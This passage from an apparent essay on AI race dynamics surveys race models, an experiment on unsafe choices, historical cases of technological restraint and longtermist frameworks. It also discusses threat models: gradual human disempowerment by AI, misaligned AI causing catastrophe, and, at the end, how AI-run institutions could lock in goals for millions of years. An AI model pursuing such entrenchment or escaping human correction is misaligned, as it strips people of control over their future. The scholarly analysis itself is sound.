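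Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The added risk of disaster matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1, which is complete safety. With more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose carelessness causes a disaster, so each takes fewer precautions.

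The table uses their formulas with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, so differences in capability can be up to twice the most a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

| What teams know about capability | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge raises the risk here because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has a particular reason to cut corners. Less enmity lowers the risk, which drops from 60 to 20 per cent with five ignorant teams if *e* falls to 0.5. More teams usually raise the risk, but they lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. At *e* = 1 and *μ* = 10, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from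 about 1.3 to 0.5 per cent.

The model concerns only knowledge of who is ahead, so it gives AI companies no reason to keep accident reports or methods for preventing accidents secret. It also has one prize and one round of choices, whereas real companies release many AI systems and can change their minds.

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies taking AI from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they aren't evidence about real risk. The model is more useful for comparing policies. If all three companies faced the same limit on the share of computing power that goes into research, they would take 69 months and the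 chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 per cent. If just one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way.

Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their research findings at once, because none could then get ahead. The earlier result on information differs because companies in that model learn about their rivals' progress rather than their discoveries, and learning that a rival is close behind gives a company a reason to hurry. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster.

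Real people don't always behave as such models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. But each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

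The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people who like taking risks would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. The evidence that falling behind also mattered is weaker than the title suggests, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers found these patterns by searching the data after their main predictions had failed, so the results need to be replicated. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would fall on everyone.

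### Losing influence without a takeover

In both race models the danger is a sudden disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without a sudden disaster and without any AI trying to seize power. The paper's argument also explains why past competition may be a poor guide to the future. Economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. They have also done so because they needed people to run them, and AI could remove that need.

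Wages account for about 60 per cent of American output, and consumer spending for about 70 per cent. If AI does a job more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't. Households then earn less, and what they want has less effect on what companies produce. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care for its citizens, as some oil-rich states already show, and it can use AI for policing that once required officers who might refuse an order. Harmful cultural ideas used to die out with the communities they ruined, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas without human believers.

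Kulveit and colleagues think each change would make the others worse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising. A government could tax the companies and share out the proceeds, but people would then rely for their income on a state that no longer depended on them. In the milder outcome, people are richer than ever but decide very little. In the worst, they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, limiting what AI may decide or own, and building faster democratic processes, but they acknowledge that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

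Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by an AI researcher, offers a serious criticism. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest for them. Governments can also tax any income that AI systems earn. This points to extreme wealth for a few people rather than the disempowerment of everyone. Only a few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies, and Davidson sees no reason why these people would compete until they lost everything if their AI systems are truthful and do what they ask. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers didn't intend.

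Davidson is probably right that the argument is weakest for people at the top. But legal ownership doesn't always bring control. Britain collects taxes in the name of a king who has no say in how the government spends them, although it took a civil war and a revolution to take that power from the monarchy. Davidson also expects a small group of leaders to coordinate fairly easily. The heads of a handful of AI companies say they can't slow down alone, but the accord their companies have signed so far doesn't address the pace of development. They may coordinate better when the danger to themselves is clearer.

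If Davidson is right, the result might not count as an evolutionary future under Assadi's definition. A world run by a few owners might be just what the dominant actors would have chosen, even if nearly everyone else hated it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one treat society as passive, describing feedback that strengthens the trend but neglecting feedback that could check it, such as strikes, political movements and open conflict. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, though the direct effect was often short-lived, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička also expects countries with different institutions to follow different paths. This makes a smooth, worldwide decline less likely, but it doesn't remove the competitive pressure, because a country whose workers win strong protections may still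 lose business to one whose workers don't.

### The fishers of Alanya

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people sometimes solve such problems themselves. Many economists had assumed that only a government could, either by managing a shared resource or by dividing it into private property. One of Ostrom's best-known cases is the fishing community of Alanya, in Turkey, which developed its own system in the 1970s.

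As Assadi describes it, the fishers limited the number of licences and listed fishing spots, spaced so that their nets didn't get in each other's way. Each licensed fisher drew lots for a starting spot and moved to the next one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers watched for cheating and enforced the rules themselves. Kaivanto (2018) uses game theory to explain why such lotteries can work. They are fair, they raise the total expected value of the fishery, and each fisher does best by following the draw as long as the others do.

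Alanya is a counterexample to the claim that only a central authority can solve these problems, but it doesn't show that people usually manage without one. The fishers deposited their agreement with the mayor and the local police, so the state had some role. Ostrom (1990) also examined two other Turkish fisheries that continued to have problems. According to a study guide by SuperSummary, these were at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, and both suffered from overfishing. In a later review, Ostrom (1999) found that local groups around the world had created many working arrangements, sometimes alone and sometimes with outside help, while other shared resources continued to decline.

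AI shares some of the conditions that helped in Alanya. There are few frontier developers, they know each other, and they deal with each other year after year. But limiting entry is harder than in Alanya, which could cap its licences. A company anywhere can start training models if it has the money and the chips, and it can build on models whose weights others have published.

Cheating is also harder to detect among AI developers than among the fishers. A fisher can see when another boat takes their turn at a spot, and has an immediate reason to object. An outsider can see a large data centre, but can't tell from the building whether it is training a more powerful model or answering customers' questions. Developers would need inspectors or technical checks to find out.

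Alanya's daily rotation may be the hardest part to reproduce. It worked because a fisher with a poor spot today would have a good one later. Developers have no later turn to wait for if they expect the first company to reach superintelligence to win nearly everything. They might accept a slower pace if an agreement gave each of them a share of the gains, whoever came first. Sharing the gains would reduce the enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Developers would also need to catch a breach before it decided the race, whereas a fisher in Alanya whose spot was taken lost only a day's catch.

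## Technologies that were delayed, restricted or given up

Technological restraint means delaying, limiting or giving up a technology that people could have developed or used. Whole countries and professions have sometimes agreed to hold back from something profitable, as the fishers of Alanya did. Matthijs Maas lists about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint, many of which he says need much more analysis.

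Maas describes the project in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the law site Verfassungsblog. Some of the technologies arrived later than they could have. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In other cases, people decided to hold off indefinitely. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas counts a technology as abandoned if people developed it before giving it up, as the United States did with the hundreds of millions of copper needles it put into orbit to reflect radio signals. He also records whether one party made the decision alone, several made it together, or outsiders imposed it.

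Only some of this is steering. The sawmill investors had no view about where sawmills would lead, and were simply misinformed about the law.

Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect, but better than the parties' interests would predict and better than people at the time often expected. Parties have tended to hold back on their own when a technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judges these features to be missing or weaker in AI, so he is much more cautious about the prospects for restraint there, and he recommends studying it as a backup strategy.

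### Valuable technologies that people left alone

AI Impacts has studied fewer cases in more depth. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms to others. The project excludes technologies that people dropped only because they cost too much.

*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, draws lessons from three cases that his colleague Jeffrey Heninger investigated. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. Safety rules in the United States made nuclear power plants about ten times as expensive to build. Deliberately infecting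 volunteers to test covid vaccines might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month, but no company did this until several vaccines had passed ordinary trials.

Korzekwa thinks social norms were a major reason these technologies were held back, particularly where regulations reinforced them. Regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Limits on use also slowed development. Builders of nuclear plants, for example, had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper. But norms can change quickly. After a leading figure in climate science broke the taboo on discussing solar geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold within two years.

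His main reservation is that the value to society was enormous in all three cases, but the value to any one decision-maker may have been much smaller. A country that paid to cool the planet would cool it for everyone, and Pfizer would not have earned trillions of dollars by ending the pandemic a month earlier. These cases are therefore weaker evidence about AI, which companies can sell.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

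In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice together DNA from different species. Some worried that a harmless gut bacterium carrying a gene from a tumour virus might infect people working with it. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments until scientists could assess the danger. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and reports that everyone observed it despite protests.

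About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, that the research should go on under strict rules. In July 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the rules, which matched each type of experiment to a level of protection, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and showers on exit. For riskier work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money.

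The feared harms never appeared, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, counts hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. The pause prevented no known disaster, though the scientists couldn't have known that beforehand, and it set their work back little. Local rules may even have helped the industry. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that regulation enabled commercial biotechnology to operate around Boston.

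Berg doubted that the same method would work for later disputes. At Asilomar the researchers themselves raised the alarm, and they settled the matter before a permanent opposition had formed. Later controversies involved much more money and deeper moral disagreement. Asilomar is a good example of acting while change is still easy, in Collingridge's sense, but scientists had agreed only to a short pause in work they all expected to resume.

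### Biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development, production and stockpiling, followed in 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for on-site inspections. Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Americans and Soviets removed both provisions.

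Soviet leaders had by then approved a massive expansion of their own programme. It grew to 40 to 50 facilities, including several that could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, traces the decision partly to rivalry with the West and partly to Soviet biologists, whose field had fallen behind and who used its military promise to win support for genetic engineering.

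In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes how officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and told Western governments about the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close it, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. According to Leitenberg, three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

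This history casts some doubt on Berg's claim that everyone observed the 1974 moratorium. Scientists who published their work seem to have observed it, but nobody outside the Soviet Union could have checked its secret laboratories.

The ban has still had some success. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, count 188 member states and find no documented case in 50 years of one state attacking another with a biological agent. The treaty is not the only reason, because such attacks were rare before it too, and most of the states best able to make these weapons had nuclear ones. In December 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told member states that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

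### Human cloning and edited children

Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Dozens of countries then outlawed the cloning of humans, and there has been no confirmed birth of a cloned person. A small religious sect claimed one in 2002 but never produced evidence. In 2018 Chinese researchers reported two cloned monkeys, so cloning a person is probably possible, though many pregnancies would likely fail.

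Limits on heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit, held for a much shorter time. *Trust in Science* finds that the debate began in much the same way as the one over recombinant DNA, with informal talks, then a published letter calling for a ban on some uses, and then a large conference. The organisers of a 2015 summit in Washington called it irresponsible to go ahead with such editing before scientists had settled the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society.

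Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. No other such births are known, so the norm seems to have recovered. But one scientist with a small team was able to break it, and outsiders learned of the experiment only after the girls were born. The incentive to edit embryos may also be growing, since American start-ups began raising money in 2025 to study it.

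### Nuclear weapons

The first attempt to limit nuclear weapons failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous atomic work. The Americans would give up their bombs only after that system was running, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have taken from this history, reports two lessons. One is that rivals can't be expected to see a plan as fair if it preserves one country's lead. The other is that a new technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible, even if most of them fail.

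Later efforts were more successful. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most other countries have promised not to acquire them, and they accept inspections. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered. Ten countries, including South Africa, went on to build a bomb, so roughly 70 per cent of the programmes ended without one. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because some of those programmes never got far.

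The treaty was one of several causes. Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and other governments gave up under pressure or because the cost was too high. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The countries with the largest arsenals have kept them. So nuclear restraint has mostly meant stopping the spread of a weapon that several countries already had.

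### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe to handle, and useful in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift upwards and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. It only required cuts in production at first, but governments later tightened it into a full phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has joined it.

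The agreement rewarded countries for joining. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Chemical companies had also found that they could sell substitutes. Some of these turned out to warm the climate, and countries made a separate agreement about them in 2016.

In 2018 scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, even though countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon afterwards. CFCs stay in the air for decades, which made it much easier for scientists with only a few sampling stations to detect a violation that no government had declared.

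### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise germs largely by shape, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and so might the viruses and other organisms that limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria.

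In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to create one, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Some of the scientists had previously wanted to build mirror cells themselves. The group thought that building one would take at least another decade.

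Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which work on mirror life to restrict. They want to keep allowing work on mirror molecules, which aren't alive and might make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. As of 2026, the limit still depends mainly on scientists and funders choosing to follow it. That has been fairly easy so far, since hardly anyone has a commercial reason to build a whole mirror cell and nobody is able to yet. It will be harder if the work gets much cheaper, perhaps with help from AI.

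### How AI compares

The entries below are rough judgements, and the last column counts from when each limit began.

| Technology | Incentive to go ahead | Substitutes | Who could do it | Detecting violations | How long the limit held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Strong for scientists | Safer experiments | Perhaps dozens of laboratories | Easy in open science | Pause of seven months, then rules that the NIH loosened |
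| Biological weapons | Moderate | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Dozens of states | Very hard | Since 1975, with a huge Soviet violation |
| Human cloning | Weak | Other fertility treatment | Many laboratories | Hard before a birth | Since the late 1990s |
| Heritable gene editing | Modest, perhaps growing | Embryo testing, for most diseases | Many laboratories | Hard before a birth | About three years, then again since 2018 |
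| Nuclear weapons | Strong for threatened states | An ally's protection | Dozens of states | Fairly easy | Since 1970, though four more states built them |
| CFCs | Moderate | Good | A limited number of producers | Easy from air samples | Since 1989, with one large known violation |
| Mirror life | Weak | Mirror molecules | Nobody yet | Probably hard | Two years, barely tested |
| Frontier AI | Very strong | Disputed | A few companies, with others behind | Mixed | No limit yet |

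AI differs most from the other cases in its incentives. Developers can earn money from each model on the way to a more dangerous one, whereas nobody could sell a partly built nuclear weapon. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later, much sooner than the owner of a nuclear plant. Governments also expect military gains from AI. It's uncertain how much of the eventual value a single company could keep, since rivals may compete the profits away.

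Whether AI has substitutes depends on what people want from it. A hospital that needs help reading scans can use a system built only for that. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil of Mechanize think nothing can substitute for machines able to do every job. They may be right in the case of a government that wants to outproduce its rivals.

The number of capable actors is more encouraging. Peter Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the computing power. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide. (This Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence, and isn't the Barnett of Mechanize.)

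Copying a model is much easier. Once a model exists, a cluster of a few chips can run it, and the weights of the best openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Although a country could prove it had dismantled a bomb, it might never be able to prove it had deleted every copy of a model.

Even the advantage at the training stage may not last. Peter Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 of the same chips after five years. At the higher rate, it would need fewer than 30 after two. AI might then become as hard to police as gene editing.

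Heninger disputes this projection in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. He expects better methods to arrive far more slowly during a long pause, because money and talented people would move to other industries. This happened to some extent with nuclear power, where countries still build designs from before 1970. It seems less certain for AI, since researchers can test many ideas on small computers and companies would still be using existing models. Peter Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months would need some limits on research as well as on chips.

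### Bad technology or deliberate choice

Some technologies may be on Maas's list because they worked poorly. Electric cars had about the same share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s. Maas attributes their decline to culture, saying that buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. The simpler explanation is that batteries stored too little energy for long journeys. Batteries have improved several times over since 1990 alone.

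The electric car looks like a poor example of restraint. Culture may have affected the engineering, since investors might have put more money into batteries if buyers in 1910 had cared more about exhaust fumes than about range. But decades of spending on batteries for other uses didn't solve the range problem either. Nuclear-powered aircraft are a doubtful example too, because cost as well as risk helped to end them.

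This doubt doesn't apply to every case. American biological weapons worked well enough for the Soviet Union to pursue the same lines of research, and South Africa had built nuclear bombs. CFCs were so useful that people kept making them illegally. Maas warns against assuming in hindsight that anything people gave up must have been useless, because then no case could ever count as restraint.

### Which cases survive in the record

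Maas thinks, probably correctly, that historians undercount restraint because dangerous weapons are remembered better than weapons that were never built. But a search for examples of restraint will also miss failed attempts, such as a ban that collapsed or a warning that everyone ignored. We can't use his list to estimate how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has made a matching list of failures. Even 160 confirmed cases would be compatible with a success rate of 90 per cent or of 5 per cent.

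Many of the cases also concern just one or two countries. Italy's ban on nuclear power did not stop France from using it, and a single country's ban on training large models might only change who builds the next one. Heninger responds that innovation in any industry tends to depend on a few cities that are hard to replace, so strict rules in the leading country can slow the whole world. He thinks it is easier to prevent a first invention than to stop others copying it. He counts only the United States and France as having developed nuclear weapons independently, which gives his view some support. American AI research may be similarly concentrated, but China also has capable developers, and any rule that bound only one of the two countries would soon test Heninger's claim.

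### Cloning and quick advantages

Mechanize points out that human cloning would take decades to pay off. This is a good objection to using cloning as evidence, and it applies equally to gene-edited children. We can't learn much from either case about whether companies would hold back from a technology that could pay off within a year.

Nuclear weapons are the better test, because they promised a large advantage soon after a country built them. Dozens of governments could have tried to acquire them and most did not. But many of those governments could rely on an ally's bombs, and the most powerful countries never gave theirs up. Biological weapons fit the same pattern, since Nixon could renounce them while keeping a nuclear arsenal. In no case in the table did every capable party give up a technology that it considered decisive and could not replace. The cases therefore don't refute this narrower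 version of Mechanize's claim, though there have been few such technologies to test it against.

The record shows that people don't always build whatever would benefit them. Restraint seems more likely when there are good substitutes, few producers, and violations that outsiders can detect. Governments can change some of these conditions. The Montreal Protocol paid poorer countries to switch, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty created inspections where there had been almost none.

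A limit on AI might also have to work better than any of these did. Korzekwa notes that the danger from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of plants, so rules that stop most of them remove most of the risk. If a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, rules as effective as those on nuclear power would still not be enough. The Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons for at least 17 years without causing a global catastrophe. Heninger finds that most global pauses on record have lasted about 50 years, and there is much less evidence for longer ones.

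## The argument for taking a long view

A pause of 50 years is long for a government, but some philosophers think that people choosing what to do about a powerful technology should also consider effects over thousands or even billions of years. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Humanity's future may be very long.
2. Some choices people make now have effects that could last for much of it.
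3. Those effects could have gone otherwise.
4. The lives of future people count.
5. So long-run effects deserve large weight in choices about powerful technologies.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead defended a strong version of this argument in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He concluded that what matters most for the world as a whole is the general path along which our descendants develop over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. He wasn't very confident in this, but thought most thoughtful people gave it too little credence. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill argued for a similar view from a wider range of moral assumptions.

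The argument depends heavily on how long the future might be. Ord notes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that humans have existed for about 300,000 years, that a typical species lasts about a million, and that the Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion. Beckstead gives humanity at least a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1 per cent chance of lasting 100 trillion years. These estimates imply an expected future of at least 10 billion years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would add 10,000 years of civilization on average.

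### Trajectory changes

Beckstead separates three kinds of benefit. Someone who cures a child's blindness gives that child a better life. The child may also grow up to be more productive, which would bring later inventions and prosperity forward very slightly. Beckstead calls this speeding up development. If Thomas Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so the main long-run effect of his work was that electric light arrived sooner. The third kind of benefit, a trajectory change, alters the path history takes and not just how fast it unfolds. For example, the US Constitution could easily have been a different document, and it still affects American policy because it is hard to amend.

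Preventing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, would be an extreme trajectory change. Nick Bostrom has proposed that anyone acting for the good of humanity as a whole should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe. Beckstead thinks this rule is too narrow, because teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might improve the whole future by a small fraction and might be much easier than preventing a catastrophe.

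*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) gives an example in which Bostrom's rule goes wrong. In the example, small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the future 5 per cent worse at every later time. If a free future is worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it 95, yet Bostrom's rule recommends accepting it because that lowers the risk of extinction.

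### The area under a curve

Toby Ord compares such changes by graphing how much value humanity achieves at each moment over time. This value could be everyone's total happiness minus their suffering, or something broader that includes knowledge or art. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, and the value of a change is the area between the old curve and the new one. The method requires that value at different times can be added up. It also leaves out any part of morality that isn't about value, such as rules that nobody may break.

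Ord studies four simple changes. An advancement makes everything happen a fixed amount of time earlier. A speed-up makes everything happen faster from now on. A gain raises the curve by a fixed amount at every later time, and an enhancement raises it by a fixed percentage.

To see how they compare, suppose that humanity has 1,000 years left and that value rises in a straight line from 100 units a year today to 300 at the end. The average is then 200 units a year and the total is 200,000 units. The last column of the table shows the same rise spread over 10,000 years. In the formulas, *v*<sub>0</sub> is the value per year now, *v*<sub>end</sub> the value per year at the end, *v̄* the average and *τ* the number of years left. The factor *g* is 1.01, for a change of 1 per cent, and the results are rounded.

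| Change | Ord's formula | 1,000 years left | 10,000 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of 1 year, same end date | (*v*<sub>end</sub> − *v*<sub>0</sub>) × 1 | +200 | +200 |
| Advancement of 1 year, end comes a year sooner | −*v*<sub>0</sub> × 1 | −100 | −100 |
| Speed-up of 1%, same end date | (*v*<sub>end</sub> − *v̄*)(1 − 1/*g*)*τ* | +1,000 | +10,000 |
| Speed-up of 1%, end comes sooner in proportion | −*v̄*(1 − 1/*g*)*τ* | −2,000 | −20,000 |
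| Gain of 1 unit a year | 1 × *τ* | +1,000 | +10,000 |
| Enhancement of 1% | (*g* − 1)*v̄τ* | +2,000 | +20,000 |

If humanity's end date stays the same, advancing all progress by a year replaces one year at today's level with one more year at the final level. If the end also comes a year sooner, humanity loses a year at today's level and gains nothing. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

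The lasting gain in the table is only 1 per cent of today's level. Over 1,000 years it is worth five times as much as the better kind of one-year advance, and over 10,000 years, fifty times as much. Ord thinks advancing everything by a year might take roughly a year's work from everyone alive.

Whether progress brings humanity's end closer depends on what causes it. An asteroid or the death of the Sun would come on the same date however fast people invent things. A war fought with a future weapon would come sooner if people invented the weapon sooner. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. He argues that historians can show how much progress has improved people's lives without showing whether it also shortens humanity's future.

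A delay is an advancement in reverse. If AI is the most likely cause of humanity's end, a delay that moved everything back by a year would add a year at today's level, but if the end has a fixed date, the same delay would lose a year at the final level. Even in the first case, a year's advance might let humanity skip a year of the risks it already faces, such as nuclear war, which could still make the advance worthwhile. A real policy on AI would also change how far AI is ahead of other things, such as the laws and defences that deal with it, rather than move everything by the same amount. Ord thinks such uneven changes could matter far more than uniform ones.

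Reducing a near-term risk of extinction works much like an enhancement. Raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 per cent multiplies the expected value of the whole future by 81/80, as would making every later moment 1.25 per cent better. For a species with a million years ahead of it, advancing progress by a year would be worth roughly as much as raising its chance of surviving the near future by one in a million. Ord considers reducing the risk by that amount much more achievable.

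### Significance, persistence and contingency

Many apparent gains don't last, because someone else would have produced them later. A scientist whose discovery would otherwise have come ten years afterwards has given the world ten years of it. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, turn this thought into a test. Significance is the value that some feature of the world adds per year. Persistence is how long the feature lasts. Contingency is the share of that time that depends on the choice. If *T* is how long the feature lasts, Δ*T* the extra time due to the choice and Δ*V* the value added, then:

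Δ*V* = (Δ*V*/Δ*T*) × *T* × (Δ*T*/*T*)

The three terms on the right are significance, persistence and contingency. The equation is true by definition, since the *T*s cancel, but it makes people estimate each part separately.

Suppose a government is about to give AI systems much of the work of its police and army. Its legislators can require those systems to refuse illegal orders, even from the head of government. As an illustration, suppose this rule is worth 3 units a year and lasts 50 years. If another legislature would have passed the same rule ten years later, passing it now makes a difference for only 10 of the 50 years. The decision's contingency is therefore 0.2, and its value is 3 × 50 × 0.2, or 30 units.

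But suppose the head of government would have used those ten years to become impossible to remove. No later legislature would then have passed the rule, so its contingency is 1 and its value is 150. If the rule also lasted 1,000 years instead of 50, it would be worth 3,000.

A determinist will doubt that the choice is contingent, because competition might force every country towards the same arrangement. That seems less likely here than for many choices about AI. Competition favours armies that fight well, and it isn't obvious that an army fights better if it will also obey an order to arrest the opposition. Persistence is harder to judge, because governments often repeal laws, and a rule that keeps a leader removable also lets later leaders try to change it.

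### Effects that fade, and how AI could make them last

The effects of most things people do fade over time. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill describes this as one of the most common objections to trying to improve the long-run future other than by preventing extinction. If the gain of 1 unit a year in the earlier example shrinks by 2 per cent every year, it adds up to about 50 units however long humanity survives, instead of 1,000 or 10,000. Even a treaty with only a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year will last about a century on average, which is a very small part of a million years.

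The main reply is that advanced AI could make some arrangements last far longer than any before. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made this case in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). Lock-in means that some feature of the world, such as its values or rulers, becomes very hard to change for a very long time.

The argument starts from the reasons regimes end. Rulers die, and their successors want different things. Officials disobey, citizens rebel and foreign armies invade. An institution run by AI could avoid most of these. Its designers could record its goals in detail by storing an AI system that has them, and keep exact copies in many places so that no single accident would destroy them all. The AI systems enforcing its rules wouldn't age. MacAskill and Assadi explain that the institution could check these systems against the stored originals and replace any whose goals had drifted.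 If a case came up that the founders hadn't foreseen, the institution could run an original copy and ask it for a ruling.

The remaining threats are external. If most of the world's economic and military power backed the institution, no human rival could defeat it. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that it could then pursue its aims for at least millions of years.

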